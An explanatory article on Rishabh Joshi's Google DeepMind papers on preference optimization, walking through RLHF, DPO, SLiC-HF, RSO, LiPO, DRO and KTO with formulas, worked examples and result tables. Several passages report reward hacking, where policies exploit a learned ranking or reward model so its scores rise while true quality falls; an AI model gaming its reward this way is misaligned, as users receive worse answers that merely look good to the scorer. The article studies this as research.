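# Rishabh Joshi's work on preference optimization: SLiC-HF, RSO, LiPO, DRO and RRM

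## Who is Rishabh Joshi, and what were these papers trying to replace?

Rishabh Joshi is a senior research engineer at Google DeepMind and a co-author of several papers from 2023 to 2025 on preference optimization, which trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. When the first of these papers appeared, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gave good results but was complicated. Most of the papers propose simpler methods intended to give equally good results.

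Joshi researched conversation before working on preference optimization. After a degree at BITS Pilani in India and a year at Samsung's research institute in Bangalore, Joshi took a master's in language technologies at Carnegie Mellon University, finishing in August 2021. Much of the work there dealt with negotiation and persuasion. *DialoGraph*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021 with Joshi as first author, is a negotiation system that represents the order of the speakers' strategies as a graph and applies a neural network to it to predict the best next strategy. Joshi reports in *Publications*, a list on a personal website, that the system beat earlier negotiation models at both predicting strategies and writing replies.

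Joshi joined Google Brain as a research engineer in October 2021, stayed on when Brain became part of Google DeepMind, and moved to a senior post in April 2024. Joshi's CV, whose newest paper dates from May 2024, lists core contributions to post-training for Bard, Gemini and Gemini 1.5. Post-training covers the stages after a model has learned to predict text. Joshi also claims in the CV that the preference-optimization research ended up in Google's language models, but doesn't specify which method went into which model, so outsiders cannot easily check this. Joshi's public views on alignment are those in the papers, which are joint work. Tianqi Liu, a Google colleague, co-wrote all six of the papers that matter most here and is first author of three.

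### RLHF step by step

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. Researchers call π the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Straight after its initial training, a model tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an untuned model that correctly completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006, then continues with unrelated text about plant breeders' rights and the calendar. RLHF became the best-known solution. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a three-step version to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

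It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good responses and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 40 contractors and roughly 13,000 training prompts for this step. But Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SLiC-HF* that the human-written summaries in common datasets often come from web documents and may not be very good, which limits any model that learns only to reproduce them.

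Next comes the preference data. People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one, so the contractors compared responses that the model had written. Each contractor saw between four and nine responses to one prompt and ranked them, and a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs. Any two contractors agreed on a pair only about 73% of the time. To learn from labels this noisy, researchers need a model of how quality turns into votes, and nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, or reward, r(x,y), and sets the chance that one response beats another by the gap between their scores:

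P(y1 beats y2) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. In each pair, y_w is the response that won and y_l is the one that lost. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), which is small when the model scores the winner well above the loser and large when it scores the loser well above the winner. InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted the choices of the contractors who supplied its training comparisons 72% of the time, about as often as the contractors agreed with one another.

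In the last step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so training the policy to raise its score can produce responses whose high scores say little about their quality. The standard remedy is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, normally the SFT model.

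InstructGPT's results show why people put up with the procedure. Contractors preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### Why PPO was costly

PPO needs four networks: the policy, the reward model, the reference policy and a value network, which estimates from a partial response how good the finished one will be. Zhao and colleagues worked out the memory and updates this required for a summarization system that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2020, where all four networks were the same size. Together, the networks took up four times as much memory as the policy's weights alone, and each training step updated two networks instead of one. With a fixed amount of memory, that means training a much smaller model.

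Generation slowed training further. PPO learns from responses that the current policy has just written, so training has to pause before the next update while the policy generates them one word fragment at a time. The OpenAI run used about a million responses in batches of 512, and each batch had to wait for the previous update. An offline method trains on a fixed set of responses, which can all be generated in parallel before training starts or taken from a set that somebody else has already collected.

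These figures describe one implementation and come from researchers who were proposing a replacement. InstructGPT's policy had 175 billion parameters, and its reward model and value network had 6 billion each, so its four networks together were about twice the size of the policy. The difficulty of using PPO is harder to quantify, but Zhao and colleagues considered it so awkward to implement and tune that they compared their method with OpenAI's existing summaries and never ran PPO themselves. They also suspected that the value network added noise, since even a human rater would struggle to judge a summary from its first few words, but they did not test this separately.

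### The objective and its exact solution

PPO is only a way of searching for a good policy. The target of the search fits on one line:

maximize E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy writes. The second is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses, multiplied by β, which sets how strongly the penalty bites. Most of the methods in Joshi's papers keep this objective in some form, so its solution is worth having in full:

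π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x)

The policy π* is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divided by Z(x), the sum of all those products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a single prompt, the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). The policy does not affect the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

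Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, equally likely under π_ref, with rewards 1 and 0, and let β = 1. The better response gets weight 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36 and the worse one 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Z is their sum, 1.86, so the optimal policy gives the better response with probability 1.36/1.86, or 73%. It still gives the worse one 27% of the time because moving further from π_ref would increase the penalty by more than the reward. Always giving the better response has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31. The 73% policy has an expected reward of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.11, for a total of 0.62. Staying at the reference policy scores 0.50.

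The Bradley-Terry model also gives 73% for a reward gap of 1, so at β = 1 the policy picks the better response exactly as often as raters would. At other values of β, the two rates differ. At β = 0.1, for example, the policy picks the better response more than 99.99% of the time, though raters still prefer it only 73% of the time. A small β turns a mild preference into a near-certainty, which is dangerous only if the reward is wrong.

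π* is easy to work out by hand when there are only two possible responses, but the formula can't be used directly on real text because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments has about 10^225 possible responses that are 50 fragments long. That is why people used PPO to search for π*.

### How DPO avoids the sum

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around Z(x). The solution itself was already known. Their step was to read it backwards, as a formula for the reward in terms of the policy:

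r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. In the two-response example, the log-ratio is log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 for the better response and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 for the worse one. Each is lower than the original reward by log Z, which is 0.62 here, but their difference is 1, the same as the reward gap.

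What remains is a formula for the probability of each human judgement that contains only the policy and the reference policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the preference pairs by minimizing

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the scores. Training no longer requires a reward model, a value network or generating responses. Each update makes the winning response more likely and the losing one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

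In Rafailov and colleagues' main test, which used models of at most 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue is weaker because the researchers could not get a public PPO model to beat an untuned base model. As a stand-in, they used best-of-128, which samples 128 responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better. These results justified trying DPO, but they give little evidence of how a well-tuned PPO would perform.

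The derivation also leaves open a practical question about where the responses come from. In Rafailov and colleagues' pipeline, the reference policy generates both responses in each pair. In practice, people prefer to reuse public datasets, whose responses often come from another model. When the original SFT model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a substitute on the winning responses, which narrows the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

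DPO is still in use. *Jais 2* (2026) used it to train a family of open models built around Arabic on more than 200,000 preference pairs. But learning from preferences is a smaller part of post-training than it once was. Lambert places it between SFT and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

### The papers in order

*SLiC-HF*, the first of Joshi's preference papers, came out in the same month as DPO, so it was a response to PPO alone. The later papers could also build on DPO. Joshi's position in each author list is in brackets, as recorded in the CV and on ML Anthology's *Joshi, Rishabh* page.

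- May 2023, *SLiC-HF* (second of six): replaces PPO with a loss that asks the policy to rate the better response above the worse one by a set margin.
- September 2023, *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, or RSO (third of seven): changes where the pairs come from, filtering the SFT model's responses so that they resemble samples from π*.
- February 2024, *LiPO* (sixth of twelve): trains on a ranked list of responses. The abstract on Google Research's *Rishabh Joshi* page treats DPO and SLiC as the special case of a list of two.
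- May 2024, *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, which introduces DRO (fifteenth of eighteen): drops the pairs and learns from single responses, each with its own rating. Rafailov is a co-author.
- ICLR 2025, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (eighth of thirteen): extends preference learning to problems that a model solves over several turns, with checked answers supplying the labels.
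- ICLR 2025, *RRM* (sixth of eighteen): changes the training of the reward model, so that features such as length have less sway over its scores.

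## How do SLiC-HF and RSO learn from pairs of responses?

SLiC-HF adapts an earlier method for fixing a weakness in SFT. SFT datasets usually contain one good response per prompt, so the model isn't trained to tell a better response from a worse one. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman et al., 2022) described a known symptom of this in beam search, which generates text by tracking several candidates and returning the most probable one. Beyond a certain number, considering more candidates makes the text worse, which wouldn't happen if the model's probabilities tracked quality.

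That paper, with Joshi as third author, introduced sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). After SFT, the model generates several candidate responses to each prompt in its training set. SLiC ranks them by their similarity to the reference response, measured using the model's internal representations. Further training then makes the higher-ranked candidates more probable than the lower-ranked ones.

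In these 2022 experiments, Zhao and colleagues tried four losses. The best one used only the order of the two candidates in a pair, not how far apart they were. It raised average word overlap with the references by 4.3% over the SFT model, while a loss that maximized expected similarity raised it by 3.5%. The difference is small, but a loss that needs only the order made it easy to use human comparisons next, since they don't show how far apart two responses are either.

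Similarity to a reference is a limited measure of quality, because a summary that improves on the reference scores lower for being different. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao and colleagues kept the loss but replaced similarity with human preference.

### The SLiC-HF loss

L = max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_ref|x)

The first term is zero when the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by at least δ, the margin. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the winner must be at least about 2.7 times as probable as the loser. Suppose the policy gives the winner a log-probability of −40 and the loser −39.5. The first term is then 1 + 40 − 39.5 = 1.5, and training raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. If they reach −38 and −40, the sum is 1 + 38 − 40 = −1, so the maximum is 0 and the term no longer affects training. This is a hinge loss, whereas DPO uses a logistic loss,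 which never reaches zero, so every pair keeps affecting training a little.

The second term, weighted by λ, raises the probability of a reference response, y_ref, which can be the human-written summary or the best of the model's own samples. This term serves the same purpose as the KL penalty but doesn't require a second copy of the SFT model in memory.

### Two sources of pairs

Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts and human-written summaries. They used 64,000 human comparisons that OpenAI had already collected, each between summaries that models had written for these posts. Their main policy had 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

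The "direct" variant trains on those comparisons unchanged. It needs no ranking model and generates no text, so it is about as easy to run as SFT. But because other models wrote the summaries, the policy may be trained to choose between texts it would never have produced.

In the "sample-rank" variant, the SFT model writes eight summaries of each post. A pairwise ranking model with 11 billion parameters, trained on the same human comparisons, then compares the summaries in a knockout tournament. Each of the seven matches yields a preference pair. On comparisons held out from training, the ranking model picked the same summary as the human raters 73% of the time, against 71% for a reward model that scored one summary at a time.

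| Training | Win rate against human-written summaries | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45% | 24 |
| Further SFT on the best of eight samples | 65% | 28 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 83% | 41 |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank | 86% | 38 |

Further SFT on the best samples added about 20 points, and SLiC-HF added about 20 more from the same kind of samples. This suggests that the policy learns a good deal from the losing summaries. The ranking model used to pick the tournament winners was also used to score these comparisons, so the 86% partly reflects how well the policy had learned to produce summaries that this model ranks highly. In a more independent test, human raters compared four anonymous summaries of each of 100 posts, and chose SLiC-HF's 73% of the time and the human-written one 13% of the time.

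The direct variant's summaries kept getting longer during training and never settled at a stable length. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar summaries from other models caused this. They used the ranking model to pick the best checkpoint, which scored 83%. That score is less impressive than it looks, because the variant without a ranking model still relied on one to decide when to stop training.

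Raters preferred the 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model's summaries to existing ones from OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model, 66% to 34%. However, the ranking model that labeled SLiC-HF's training pairs was nearly twice as large as OpenAI's reward model. When an 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels instead, the split was 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. The two teams' SFT models, which had no preference training, also split 56% to 44%.

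SLiC-HF's summaries were also longer than PPO's, at 37 words against 33, and quality was similar once Zhao and colleagues controlled for length. The comparison covers only one set of PPO outputs, from 2020. It is decent evidence that SLiC-HF could match that system with much less compute, but weak evidence that it was better.

### DPO and SLiC as classifiers

Four months later, *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) put SLiC and DPO into one framework. Both methods train a classifier that uses the gap between two responses' log-probabilities to predict which one people preferred. DPO uses the logistic loss, which makes it a form of logistic regression, while SLiC uses the hinge loss, as support vector machines do.

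SLiC is close to a support vector machine version of DPO, but it uses raw log-probabilities, whereas DPO first subtracts those of the reference policy. Suppose the winner is a long response with a log-probability of −60 under the SFT model, and the loser is a short one at −40. With a margin of 1, SLiC has to raise the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's by 21 before its hinge loss reaches zero. After the subtraction, both responses start at zero, so a shift of 1 is enough. Liu and colleagues added the subtraction and called this version "hinge-norm". They also dropped the y_ref term, having found no clear benefit from it at any weight between 0.5 and 500.

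### Sampling from the optimal policy

Liu and colleagues designed RSO to use pairs of responses that the optimal policy π* would write. They argued that the policy should learn from these because training is supposed to bring it close to π*. Existing human comparisons rarely include such responses, and SLiC-HF's sample-rank pairs come from the SFT policy, where training starts.

Liu and colleagues state that maximum-likelihood estimation of π* requires pairs sampled from π*. Their equation doesn't depend on this, because the Bradley-Terry formula holds for any two responses, regardless of where they came from. Efficiency is a better argument for sampling from π*, because with limited data and an imperfect model, labels are most useful on the kinds of responses that the finished policy will have to choose between.

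The sum Z(x) makes it impossible to sample from π* directly, but rejection sampling gets around that. It draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and discards some of the draws at random, so that the survivors follow a different distribution. Here the easy distribution is the SFT policy. Under π*, each response has exp(r/β)/Z(x) times its SFT probability, so its chance of surviving should be proportional to that factor. Dividing by the largest such factor turns it into a probability, and Z(x) cancels:

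P(accept y) = exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β)

Here r_max is the highest reward among the candidates that the sampler has not yet accepted. A pairwise ranking model compares each candidate with one randomly chosen SFT response, and the candidate's reward is its log-odds of winning. A candidate with an 88% chance of winning therefore gets a reward of 2.

Take three candidates with rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and let β = 0.5:

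- Reward 2: exp(0) = 1, so the sampler always accepts it.
- Reward 1.5: exp(−1) = 0.37.
- Reward 0.5: exp(−3) = 0.05.

The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each candidate and accepts the candidate if the number is below that candidate's acceptance probability. At β = 5, the three probabilities would be 1, 0.90 and 0.74, and the accepted responses would look much like ordinary SFT samples. At β = 0.05, the second candidate would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being accepted. As β approaches zero, the sampler accepts only the highest-scoring response, which is best-of-N.

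Many researchers use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-N followed by SFT on the winners. Lambert describes that recipe as one of the most widely used and least documented in the field. In Liu and colleagues' framework, best-of-N is the extreme case in which the reward model is trusted completely. Of the β values they tried (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 gave the highest win rate, even when the ranking model itself was the judge.

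In the experiments, the SFT model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, the sampler kept eight different ones, and the ranking model labelled them in four pairs. Sampling and ranking took less than 10% of the total training time. The procedure matches π* for the learned reward only in the limit of infinitely many candidates. With 64, r_max is the highest reward in the batch, and the sampler can't select a good response that the SFT model didn't write.

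### What RSO gained

Liu and colleagues compared three sources of pairs on TL;DR and on Anthropic's dataset of conversations with helpfulness judgements. All three use DPO's logistic loss in the 2023 results below. The AI judge was Google's PaLM 2-L, and its columns give each policy's win rate against the responses in the dataset. Human raters saw one response from each of the three policies and picked the best, with ties allowed.

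| Source of pairs | TL;DR: AI judge, 770M policy | TL;DR: AI judge, 11B policy | TL;DR: human choice | Dialogue: AI judge, 770M policy | Dialogue: AI judge, 11B policy | Dialogue: human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human comparisons (DPO) | 67.7% | 85.0% | 21% | 24.0% | 52.8% | 15% |
| SFT samples, labelled by the ranking model | 69.0% | 85.7% | 10% | 39.6% | 66.8% | 22% |
| Rejection sampling (RSO) | 71.9% | 86.0% | 48% | 41.0% | 70.3% | 31% |

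RSO comes first in every column, but rejection sampling accounts for only part of its lead. On dialogue, most of the gain over DPO came from having the model write its own responses and the ranking model label them. For the smaller policy, this added almost 16 points, and rejection sampling added another 1.4. On TL;DR, rejection sampling mattered more for the smaller policy, but for the larger one RSO's total lead over DPO was one point. Keeping all 64 SFT samples and running a full tournament between them reached 71.1% on TL;DR, less than a point behind RSO, so a simpler method with more labelling may get most of the benefit.

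Human raters favoured RSO more strongly on summaries, choosing it 48% of the time and DPO 21%. They chose the policy trained on SFT samples only 10% of the time, although the AI judge put it slightly ahead of DPO. RSO would have taken most of the SFT-sample policy's votes if the two wrote similar summaries and RSO's were a little better. That can't be the whole explanation, because raters also gave the SFT-sample policy a lower average quality score than DPO, 3.74 against 3.84 out of 5. The same pattern appeared with the hinge-norm loss, so it probably wasn't a fluke of one training run, but Liu and colleagues don't explain it.

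The logistic and hinge-norm losses performed about equally well. SLiC's original hinge loss showed signs of reward hacking on TL;DR. With RSO's pairs, it scored higher than the logistic loss when measured by the ranking model used in training (93.4% against 92.4%), but lower when measured by PaLM 2-L (69.3% against 71.9%). With the existing human comparisons, it was ahead by 2.6 points on the first measure and behind by 7.2 on the second.

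Liu and colleagues also trained a separate "gold" reward model as a check, and the hinge loss scored higher under that model too. Although the gold model was built on a different language model, it learned from the same human comparisons and may have picked up the same flaws, so it is a poor safeguard against this kind of error.

RSO's experiments include no PPO baseline. Liu and colleagues wrote that they lacked expertise in RLHF and relied on DPO's published results as evidence that DPO was competitive. The paper therefore shows that RSO improves on DPO and SLiC, but not how any of the three compares with well-tuned reinforcement learning.

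### Offline or online?

RSO generates all its responses before training begins, so as the policy changes, those responses become less like the ones it would now write. Online methods avoid this by generating and labelling new responses throughout training, but that brings back the waiting that made PPO slow. Joshi and his co-authors compared the two approaches directly in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024). They found that online versions of DPO and a related method clearly beat the offline versions on summarization with a 770-million-parameter model, but cautioned that the set-up strongly favoured online training because the starting policy could already write good summaries.

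Later work gives reasons to expect online training to have an advantage. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) traces part of this advantage to the KL penalty. DPO's loss includes the penalty only implicitly, and this implicit penalty matches the real one only when the training responses come from the current policy. As the policy moves away from the reference, the implicit penalty weakens, and unlabelled responses can gain probability. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the problem without sampling new responses by giving more weight, up to a cap, to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate.

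*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compares online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, with offline learners that sample only from the starting policy. It proves that the offline learners' overhead can be exponentially larger, provided that the online method uses big enough batches. But *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that an online method still learns only from what the policy produces, so it can't easily discover good behaviour that the policy almost never shows.

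All this assumes that the labels on the new responses are right. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption at NVIDIA in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, using a strong reward model in place of the humans whose preferences training is meant to satisfy. When a 70-billion-parameter policy was trained with access to this "true" judge, online training beat offline training, with win rates over the SFT model of 85.5% and 81.0% respectively on unfamiliar prompts. When the online method had to use a reward model learned from the preference data, as it normally would with human raters, its win rate fell to 52.2%, barely better than no preference training. The learned model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell.

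RSO also depends on a learned model, but this result may not carry over to it because the offline data differed. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the SFT model had generated the offline responses, so new samples had less mismatch to correct. In RSO's experiments, the existing comparisons came from other models. RSO also trains only on responses sampled from the SFT policy, which leaves less opportunity to exploit the ranking model's errors.

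Other evidence supports RSO's use of a separate preference model. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, studied versions of DPO that alternate between sampling and training, and identified the explicit preference model as a key reason they outperform purely offline versions. If so, some of the benefit that people credit to fresh data comes from the preference model, which an offline method can also use.

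Lambert judges that DPO and similar methods perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but notes that developers of leading models still use them because they are simple and quick to experiment with. *OffSeeker* (2026) reports choosing offline DPO for an AI research agent because online reinforcement learning was too expensive. Its method resembles sample-rank. The SFT model makes several attempts at each task, and the two best and two worst form four preference pairs.

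The training of some recent open models departs from RSO's premise that response pairs should resemble what π* would write. Lambert describes how the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took winning responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and losing ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. The idea, known as delta learning, is that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

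## What if the feedback is a ranked list, a single rating or a checked answer?

RSO kept eight responses to each prompt but compared them in only four of the 28 possible pairs. This left out most of the information the ranking model could have supplied, including how clearly one response beat another. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) set out to use the whole ranked list.

### LiPO and ranked lists

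Raters often produce lists anyway, as InstructGPT's contractors did, because that way they read each prompt only once. To learn from these lists, Liu and colleagues borrowed from learning-to-rank, the field that trains search engines to order their results. They treat the prompt as the search query and the responses as the documents to be ranked.

Suppose a ranking model scores three responses to one prompt 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and three responses to another prompt 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, where higher is better. The first three range from excellent to terrible, while the second three are nearly tied. DPO and SLiC use only the order of the responses, so they train the model to separate the near-ties as strongly as the clear wins.

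LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues recommend, gives each pair its own weight:

L = Σ Δ_ij · log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))), summed over pairs where ψ_i > ψ_j

Δ_ij = |2^(ψ_i) − 2^(ψ_j)| · |1/log(1 + τ_i) − 1/log(1 + τ_j)|

Here ψ_i is a response's label, and s_i is β log(π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)), the same quantity that DPO compares. τ_i is the response's position when the list is sorted by the policy's current scores. If every weight were 1, the loss would be DPO's loss summed over all the pairs in the list.

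Take labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and suppose the policy already ranks the responses in that order. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

- 0.9 against 0.5: 0.24
- 0.9 against 0.1: 0.57
- 0.5 against 0.1: 0.06

The labels 0.9 and 0.5 are as far apart as 0.5 and 0.1, but the pair at the top of the list gets nearly four times the weight. The formula also distinguishes the two lists that DPO treats alike, giving the pair of best and worst responses a weight of 0.71 in the list with clear differences and 0.014 in the near-tie.

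In the main experiments, a 770-million-parameter SFT model wrote eight responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared every pair, and each response's label was its average chance of winning. The table gives win rates against the responses in the datasets, measured by the same ranking model and by PaLM 2-L.

| Loss | TL;DR: ranking model | TL;DR: AI judge | Dialogue: ranking model | Dialogue: AI judge |
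|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each label separately | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Hinge-norm (SLiC), all pairs | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Listwise DPO, which fits the whole order at once | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

DPO used the same eight responses and all their pairs, so this is a fair test of the weights. Under the AI judge, the weights added about three points on dialogue and one on summaries, though the summary gain is within the margin of error. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the gains were about one point on each task. Human raters favoured LiPO-λ more strongly. They picked its summary 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO and 16% for listwise DPO. The gap was smaller on dialogue, at 27%, 20% and 20%.

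Most of the losses, including DPO, did better with more than two responses per prompt, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew. Longer lists take more work to label, since comparing every pair requires 28 comparisons for eight responses and 120 for sixteen.

The weights also depend on how far apart the responses are in quality, which a human ranking doesn't show. Liu and colleagues tried human rankings of three responses from the OpenAssistant dataset, which amounts to using evenly spaced labels. LiPO-λ beat DPO by 27.1% to 25.5%, a difference of only two or three of the 155 test prompts.

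The squared-error loss did worst by far, and Liu and colleagues concluded that individual labels are not enough without comparisons. But the loss itself is flawed because it pushes each s_i towards the response's label, and the eight labels average about 0.5. At the β of 0.05 used here, a score of 0.5 means a response is about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the SFT model. The policy cannot make all of its typical responses that much more likely at once, because probabilities must sum to 1. DRO uses nearly the same loss with a term that corrects this.

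### DRO and single ratings

A chatbot user normally sees one response and may click thumbs up or thumbs down, which gives no pair to learn from. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue that such ratings are cheaper and far more plentiful than paid comparisons. They also expect comparisons to become harder to collect as models improve, since raters will struggle to choose between two strong answers. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), needs only a prompt, one response and a numerical rating r.

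DRO starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, rearranged as

r(x,y) − V*(x) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where V*(x) = β log Z(x)

It then trains the policy π and an estimate V to make the two sides equal, by minimizing the average of

½(r(x,y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²

In the earlier example of two equally likely responses, with β = 1, V* is log Z, or 0.62. Subtracting this from the rewards of 1 and 0 gives 0.38 and −0.62. These equal the log-ratios of the 73% policy, so the loss is zero for that policy and V*.

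Without V, the targets would be 1 and 0. To reach them, the policy would have to give the better response a probability of 1.36 while keeping the worse one at 0.5. If both responses appeared equally often in the data, the best compromise would be to give the better one about 66% of the time. V cancels between the two responses in a DPO pair, but DRO trains on single responses, so it has to learn V.

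V also adjusts each rating for how easy the prompt is. A rating of 0.6 is low if V is 0.8 for that prompt, but high if V is 0.3. Many reinforcement learning methods subtract a similar baseline just to reduce noise. Leaving it out doesn't change what they learn on average, but only if the current policy generated the responses. DRO's responses come from a fixed dataset, so leaving V out or getting it wrong would push the policy towards the wrong solution.

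Richemond and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that π* and V* together minimize the loss. The loss is an average of squares, so it can't fall below zero, and it equals zero at π* and V*. They also prove that no other pair minimizes it, provided that the model that produced the data has exactly the same set of possible responses as π_ref. If the loss is zero for every possible response, π must be π_ref multiplied by exp((r − V)/β), and only one value of V makes those probabilities add up to 1. Training can therefore adjust π and V separately without enforcing the link between them.

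Real datasets have far fewer rated responses per prompt than the theorem assumes. If each prompt had only one, a value network could memorize the ratings, setting V(x) equal to r for each prompt. The loss would then be zero even if the policy never moved from π_ref. DRO works only if the value network makes similar predictions for similar prompts instead of memorizing their ratings.

At each training step, DRO draws a batch of rated responses and updates two networks:

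- The value network moves its estimate V(x) towards r − β log(π/π_ref).
- The policy makes a response more likely if its rating is above V(x) and less likely if it is below. A penalty on the squared log-ratio pulls the policy back towards π_ref.

DRO doesn't generate responses during training or train a reward model, but it does bring back the value network that DPO had removed.

### How DRO compares with KTO

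DRO's main rival was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO needs only a label of desirable or undesirable. With its default settings, the loss is

1 − σ(β(log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − z0)) for a desirable response

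and the same with the sign inside σ reversed for an undesirable one. The reference point z0 estimates how far the policy has moved from π_ref. The loss flattens out at both ends, so responses with extreme log-ratios barely affect training. That protects the policy from mislabelled examples, but it can also make it ignore difficult ones that it needs to learn.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They made most of their data from preference pairs by relabelling the winner as desirable and the loser as undesirable. When they kept only one response per prompt, KTO still slightly outperformed DPO despite using 72% less data.

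KTO uses a single z0 for every prompt in a training batch. Richemond and colleagues object that this amounts to assuming Z(x) is the same for all of them, whereas DRO learns a separate value for each prompt. They compared the methods on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, with PaLM 2 as the judge:

| Comparison | 770M policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|
| DRO's win rate against SFT | 78.9% | 81.5% |
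| KTO's win rate against SFT | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO's win rate against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO clearly beat KTO at both model sizes, though its lead shrank with the larger model. Part of the lead may come from how the researchers prepared the data. DRO was trained on the numerical ratings, while KTO was trained only on whether each rating was above or below its batch's average. A mediocre response could therefore count as desirable in one batch and undesirable in another. With real thumbs-up data, both methods would have only two values to train on, and DRO would lose this advantage.

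The researchers tuned KTO by trying β values of 0.1, 1 and 5. The best was 5, the highest they tried, so a wider search might have improved KTO's results. That value is also ten times the highest that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend.

DRO performed much better with a separate value network. In shorter training runs, the standard version beat SFT 76.6% of the time, but this fell to 55.5% when one network served as both policy and value function. Keeping two networks but using a single value for the whole batch gave 72.1%, which supports estimating V separately for each prompt.

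### Does this work with real user feedback?

Richemond and colleagues suggest that DRO could use orders of magnitude more data, because users, rather than paid raters, would supply it. Their experiments don't test this. They used UltraFeedback, a curated research dataset, and rescaled its ratings to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Some prompts could appear with several rated responses. Real users choose whether to click, apply different standards and may reward an answer for agreeing with them.

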